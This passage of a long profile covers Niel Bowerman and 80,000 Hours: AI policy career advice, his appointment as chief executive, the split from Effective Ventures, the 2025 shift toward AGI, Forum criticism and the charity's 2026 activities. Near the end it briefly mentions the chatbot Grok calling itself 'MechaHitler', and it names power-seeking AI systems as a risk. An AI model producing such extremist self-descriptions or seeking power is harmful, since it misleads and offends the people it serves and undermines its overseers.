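These actions support Bowerman's first premise, but they are less encouraging about what one specialist can do. A new president reversed the chip policy, and well-informed civil servants, however many there were, could not have guaranteed that it would survive. The ban and the order also show the federal government using its power to stop other people from regulating AI, a possibility the article hardly discusses.

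Shorter AI timelines have changed the career advice most. The old article cites a survey of experts whose median estimate for the full automation of human jobs was 122 years away. The 2025 guide tells people what to do if they expect the most important decisions within three to five years. It says a PhD is generally not worth the time for a policy career, and favours shorter or part-time master's courses over long law degrees. 80,000 Hours' *Many AI policy careers won't matter* (2026) likewise tells readers to avoid qualifications that take years, and to be ready for "policy windows", the short periods when an issue gets enough attention for laws to change. For example, Congress passed the PATRIOT Act, which greatly expanded government surveillance, about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

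80,000 Hours doesn't apply this rule everywhere. Its general career review, *AI policy in the US government*, still calls law degrees and PhDs useful and says senior roles often require or strongly prefer an advanced degree. Its advice on the Department of Defense is also inconsistent. The 2025 guide lists the department among the especially promising places to work, while the career review warns of significant potential for harm there and says the charity hasn't recommended many of the department's jobs.

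Both guides add state governments, which the old article left out. California passed a law in September 2025 that requires large AI developers to publish their plans for reducing catastrophic risks, and New York followed with its own transparency rules in January 2026. Neither guide repeats Bowerman's advice to choose a job at an AI company over a similar one in Washington. The career review treats company experience as one of several ways to show expertise.

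It is also more specific about how a well-meaning official might do harm. They could tie AI safety to one political camp, give the impression that someone has the risks under control, or hold back very beneficial technology. Passing a law may not be enough. Congress passed major laws on opioids in 2016 and 2018, but they dealt mainly with prescriptions while illegally made fentanyl was driving the increase in deaths.

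The 23-year-old with two offers would probably get different advice today. A job in Congress often requires only a bachelor's degree. The 2025 guide says a strong performer can go from intern to an influential policy role in two or three years, about as long as the master's would take. Someone who expects the big decisions to come soon should probably take the job and study part-time if they still want the degree.

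## What has he changed at 80,000 Hours as chief executive, and why?

Bowerman took over after more than a year of temporary leadership. In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder Sam Bankman-Fried had been one of effective altruism's largest donors, collapsed. Howie Lempel, then chief executive of 80,000 Hours, went to run the UK half of Effective Ventures, the pair of British and American charities that legally housed 80,000 Hours. Brenton Mayer filled in for him, and in October 2023 Lempel decided not to come back. In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours admitted that the long period of temporary leadership had made it harder to plan ambitiously.

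Wiblin, who hosts the charity's podcast, sat on the selection committee with MacAskill, the philosopher Hilary Greaves, Simran Dhaliwal and Max Daniel. The committee considered three internal candidates, dozens of people others had suggested and dozens more who applied. It scored the leading candidates on good judgement, ability to inspire, social skills, making good use of people, drive, resilience, commitment to the mission and knowledge of the organisation. The evidence included staff surveys, take-home tests and candidates' accounts of their biggest successes and mistakes. The boards of both Effective Ventures charities approved the choice of Bowerman, who became chief executive in January 2024.

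Bowerman had impressed the committee with his use of evidence in difficult strategic decisions and his habit of starting projects and then handing them over to others. He was also frank about his weaknesses. The committee expected him to "shift its strategy to keep up with events in the world", so it chose him partly to make changes, although Wiblin didn't say which ones.

### Leaving Effective Ventures

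80,000 Hours had decided to leave Effective Ventures before Bowerman became chief executive. Staff looked into the move in May 2023, and the charity made the decision public that December in *Announcing our plan to become an independent organisation*. It wanted a governing structure and office systems that suited its own work, and less exposure to other organisations' financial, legal and reputational troubles. Effective Ventures housed several projects, including Giving What We Can and the Centre for Effective Altruism, so a problem at one could affect the rest. The trustees of its British half, EV UK, decided in November 2023 to turn all of EV UK's projects into independent organisations, and EV UK expects to wind down in 2026 or later (EV UK, 2025).

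The separation took effect on 1 April 2025, and 80,000 Hours (2025) announced it in May. The organisation now consists of two British bodies. 80,000 Hours Limited, a non-profit company, runs the website, podcast, job board and advising. The 80,000 Hours Foundation, a registered charity, handles donations and owns the intellectual property. Each has its own board, and Anna Weldon sits on both.

The new boards still have close ties to the movement. Weldon was chief operating officer of the Centre for Effective Altruism and had served on the Effective Ventures board. Another director, Alex Lawsen, used to manage 80,000 Hours' advisers and worked at Open Philanthropy. 80,000 Hours didn't expect independence to change its programmes. Most of the extra work fell on its operations staff, who had to take over finance, personnel and governance from Effective Ventures.

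### The decision to concentrate on AGI

80,000 Hours and Bowerman (2025) announced the larger change on the Effective Altruism Forum on 20 March 2025, in *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI*. The charity would now put its active effort into helping people make the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well. It had ranked AI as its top problem since 2016, but other problems would now get much less staff time.

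They gave several reasons. AGI by 2030 had become plausible, though "far from guaranteed", and this was much sooner than most of the staff would have predicted five years earlier. The risks were large and few people were working on them. Governments had not yet settled the laws and norms for AI, so people who started soon could still shape them. The charity could help more people do so, and thought this was probably the best way to do good over the long term.

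To support the date, they cited four things:

- a forecast on Metaculus, a website that pools people's predictions
- work by the research group Epoch on what might limit the growth of AI models
- the views of insiders at AI companies
- a report from another research group, Convergence Analysis, on the arguments for and against AGI coming soon

The insiders know the technology best, but they also have a commercial reason to sound confident. Bowerman wrote the next day that he hadn't read a recent report by Zershaaneh Qureshi of Convergence Analysis, probably the one the announcement cites. The version on 80,000 Hours' own site, *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), replaces the list with a link to a new article.

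On 4 April Bowerman set out tentative plans for each programme:

- new articles would all be relevant to AI safety, while older pages on other subjects would stay online with less promotion
- about 80 per cent of podcast episodes would be about AI, compared with about 40 per cent in the previous two years
- advisers would still speak to people interested in other leading problems, including animal welfare, but would set a higher bar for applicants not mainly interested in AI
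- the job board would probably list fewer jobs in global health, climate and animal welfare, and would choose them more automatically, with help from outside evaluators such as GiveWell
- headhunting, which already concentrated on AI, would continue to do so
- the new video programme would mostly cover topics relevant to AGI

The changes vary by programme because covering other causes takes less effort in some than in others. Adding a job in malaria control takes little time away from finding jobs in AI, especially if software does the searching, but an article about malaria takes the place of an article about AI. The focus on AI still allows some neighbouring subjects, because staff were to judge a piece of work by how much it would help AI go better, not by how closely it was related to AI. An article on pandemics could qualify, because AI may make it easier to create dangerous pathogens.

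Advising calls were already becoming harder to get before 80,000 Hours announced the new strategy. Between 2022 and 2024, applications rose from 5,663 to 9,444 while the number of calls fell slightly, so it went from holding about one call for every four applications to about one for every seven.

### What critics said, and how he answered

Nick Laing, a Forum user, wrote on 20 March that the news could feel like a "kick in the teeth" to people working on global health and animal welfare. He thought the upbeat announcement barely acknowledged them. Bowerman apologised on 21 March. He said he had come into effective altruism through global health, was "incredibly grateful" for work on both causes, and didn't want anyone to feel bad about doing it. Later that day he said he wished the announcement had conveyed more regret.

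That answer addressed tone, but critics were also worried about losing a service. In its announcement, 80,000 Hours conceded that other causes would become more neglected, and pointed readers to Animal Advocacy Careers and to Probably Good, which gives career advice across several causes. A user called Rockwell replied on 21 March that small, new projects could not quickly replace thirteen years of refinement, public trust and search rankings. She wanted 80,000 Hours to keep its broad service and launch the AI work under another name. Bowerman had mentioned that the Centre for Effective Altruism would stay open to many causes, but its chief executive, Zachary Robinson, wrote on 25 March that it didn't currently have the staff to provide general career advice.

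Another user, Jakob Lohmar, argued on 22 March that at least one organisation should advise people across all causes, and that 80,000 Hours was the obvious one. A user called Jason countered the next day that at least one organisation should be very good at AI careers right now, and that perhaps only 80,000 Hours could manage that quickly. Both can be right, so the choice depends on which gap somebody else could fill sooner. Jason's argument is stronger if AGI may be five years away, because general advice can more easily wait while Probably Good grows. If AGI is decades away, there is time to build a separate AI organisation and much less reason to give up the broad one.

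Arden Koehler, who led the website, said staff were still considering a second site for AI. They weren't planning a new organisation, because starting one would take a lot of work and they thought the change was urgent.

Laing also objected that the charity was a main route into effective altruism. Bowerman answered on 21 March that its purpose was to help solve the world's most pressing problems, not to get people into the movement, although he thought the movement and its values were a big part of that. Laing replied, correctly, that 80,000 Hours brought in a great many people whether it meant to or not. In a 2024 survey of the movement, 59 per cent of respondents named 80,000 Hours as important for getting involved, more than named anything else.

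Bowerman's answer explains the charity's priorities, but leaves open whether narrowing them would also lose it people who would later work on AI. Romain Barbe, who managed the French translation of the charity's career guide, said on 21 March that he would probably have skipped 80,000 Hours if it had been a website about AI careers when he first came across it. He arrived with a general wish to do good, came to see existential risk as a top priority, and now gives more to AI than to anything else. An organiser at the University of Chicago expected his group to stop sending newcomers to the charity for advice. Koehler accepted that the audience might shrink, but hoped the urgency of the new message would attract others, such as older people.

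### How big a bet is it?

Laing called the decision "some bet to make". Bowerman replied on 21 March that every option involved an important bet. He thought there was also a downside if visitors to the site didn't quickly understand how urgent the charity considered AI to be. He added that he might be wrong.

A simple calculation shows why the charity could reasonably make this bet without being sure about AGI. Suppose an article on AI careers does 5 units of good if AGI arrives by 2030 and 1 unit if it doesn't, while an article on another problem does 2 units either way. If *p* is the chance of AGI by 2030, the AI article does more good on average when

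$$5p + (1 - p) > 2$$

which means when *p* is above 25 per cent. At 30 per cent, the AI article is worth 2.2 units on average and is the better choice. But seven times out of ten, AGI would not arrive by 2030 and the other article would have done more good.

These values are invented, and the charity didn't publish its own. It called AGI by 2030 "plausible", which could mean a chance well above or well below the break-even point. It did promise to identify signs that the strategy was going wrong. On 30 March, one user suggested that it commit to returning to a broader focus if AI investment or progress fell below a stated level by 2030. Bowerman didn't set one in his comments in the thread.

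David Mathers objected on 20 March to the use of the Metaculus forecast. Although the question mentioned AGI, an AI could meet its criteria by passing tests of coding and general knowledge, assembling a complicated model car and imitating a human in conversation. The criteria did not require it to do work lasting days or weeks, or to learn new tasks as fast as a person does. An AI might therefore pass and still be unable to replace most office workers.

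Bowerman agreed the next day that the forecast was a "mediocre proxy". He said the charity had included it mainly to show how far expectations had moved. His colleague Cody Fenwick said the forecast date was about 2056 to 2058 in March 2022 and 2030 three years later. Such a large change on the same question is good evidence that AI progress surprised forecasters, but we can't infer from it when AI will be able to do the things Mathers listed.

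Bowerman also gave the definition of AGI that 80,000 Hours mostly uses internally, which comes from researchers at DeepMind. Under this definition, AGI is AI that performs as well as at least half of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Unlike the Metaculus question, it requires the ability to learn but not robotics. He thought that AI might become strategically important before it met this definition, for example by automating AI research. If so, the date of AGI matters less than the date when AI starts to speed up its own development.

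### His view on a pause

Greg Colbourn argued on 20 March that the charity should put a significant share of its resources into slowing or stopping AGI. Bowerman replied that day with what he called a brief sketch of his current view. He agreed that more time to prepare would be really useful, all else equal, but he doubted that a "really effective" pause was achievable. He was more hopeful than Colbourn about other ways to reduce the risks. He also guessed that he put the chance of catastrophe lower than Colbourn did, but he didn't give a number.

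Colbourn asked why surviving AGI without a pause should be easier than getting a pause. The question is fair, because doubts about a pause don't make the alternatives more likely to work. Bowerman had already said he didn't have time to discuss the pros and cons, and the thread shows no further reply from him.

Geoffrey Miller made a related criticism on 21 March, saying that 80,000 Hours had done a lot of harm by encouraging young effective altruists to join AI companies, which hired them, used them to look responsible and kept racing. Koehler replied the next day that she was much less pessimistic than Miller about AGI going well. She thought that work on how to pause fell within the new strategy, but that trying to get the whole world to stop would be a bad plan. She didn't address his criticism about jobs at AI companies, which bears on Bowerman's old advice to start at one.

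### 80,000 Hours in 2026

The charity has kept to the strategy and grown quickly. 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* for late 2025 reported 50 staff, and about 20 more joined in the first half of 2026. In a strategy document from May, 80,000 Hours (2026) says it now concentrates on "existential-scale" problems from advanced AI, such as systems that seek power, people who use AI to seize power, and biological weapons. It still calls itself cause-neutral, meaning it would change course if it came to think another problem was more pressing. It expects AI that can do most economically valuable thinking work by 2040 and perhaps much sooner, but says it chose a conservative date so the document wouldn't become outdated.

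The older material is still on the 80,000 Hours website. In September 2026, the site's main menu had a separate entry for *How to use your career to mitigate AI risk* next to the career guide, and still listed factory farming, global health and climate change among the "core problems". The charity also scheduled a new edition of the career guide with Penguin Random House for May 2026, with two added chapters on AI.

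Video has brought the most visible results. The charity launched a YouTube channel, AI in Context, in July 2025. According to 80,000 Hours, its first long video, about a fictional forecast called *AI 2027*, had 5.1 million views by the time of the review. Another, about the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", passed three million. The programme aims to change people's careers as well as reach viewers, and the charity hadn't yet decided how to measure its success.

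The headhunting figures come closer to measuring effects. Between 2023 and mid-2025 the team ran 491 candidate searches and learned of 24 placements in which the search had made some difference, or about one for every twenty searches. Staff then used AI to cut their work on a search from 2–5 hours to as little as five minutes, and more than doubled their previous quarterly record. By the end of 2025 they had moved some effort back to searches led by people with AI assistance, because they thought a few excellent candidate lists for the most important employers were worth more than many good ones.

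The job board's results are mixed. 80,000 Hours surveyed 91 organisations and learned of about 181 new placements. Among the 45 organisations that gave usable answers, the board supplied about a fifth of the top candidates. But employers were getting more weak applicants from it than in 2024. The board also missed its target for clicks at the end of 2025 because staff were working on other features.

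These figures don't show whether the new strategy does more good than the old one would have done. Much of the growth in staff also came before Bowerman took over. The charity had the equivalent of 24 full-time staff and contractors in 2022, 34 in 2023 and 37 in 2024. In an earlier comment on the Forum, Bowerman said the charity couldn't share much of its evidence of impact because it contained personal details, but that a review planned for spring 2024 might provide more information. The review came out in September 2025. It was deliberately brief, and its writers warned that a fuller one would have been less positive.

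By late 2026 the charity was doing more than giving career advice. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin recommended putting pressure on the companies as a career, through investigations, campaigns and objections from their own staff. He also asked their employees to reconsider whether their jobs were still the best way to do good. This was quite different from Bowerman's 2019 advice and closer to Miller's view of the companies, although Wiblin still wanted more staff to speak up from inside. On 25 November, in *Feel powerless about AI risk*, Wiblin (2026) appealed to the general public, who he thought could probably influence AI even more than the companies. The charity had meanwhile advertised for its first senior in-house lawyer, partly to find out how much policy work a British charity can do.

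Wiblin, writing under his own name, now calls slowing the most advanced AI development "unambiguously necessary". A public search found no later statement by Bowerman on a pause. As of March 2026, the newest comment on Bowerman's Forum profile is a quotation from Daniel Ellsberg, the nuclear-war planner who became a whistle-blower. Ellsberg said he acted as if there was still a chance of escaping the danger, and wished he had started fifty years earlier.

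Bowerman is still chief executive, according to the 80,000 Hours staff page. The charity announced several senior leadership changes in its update for the first half of 2026, including Mayer's move from operations to special projects, but none to Bowerman's post.
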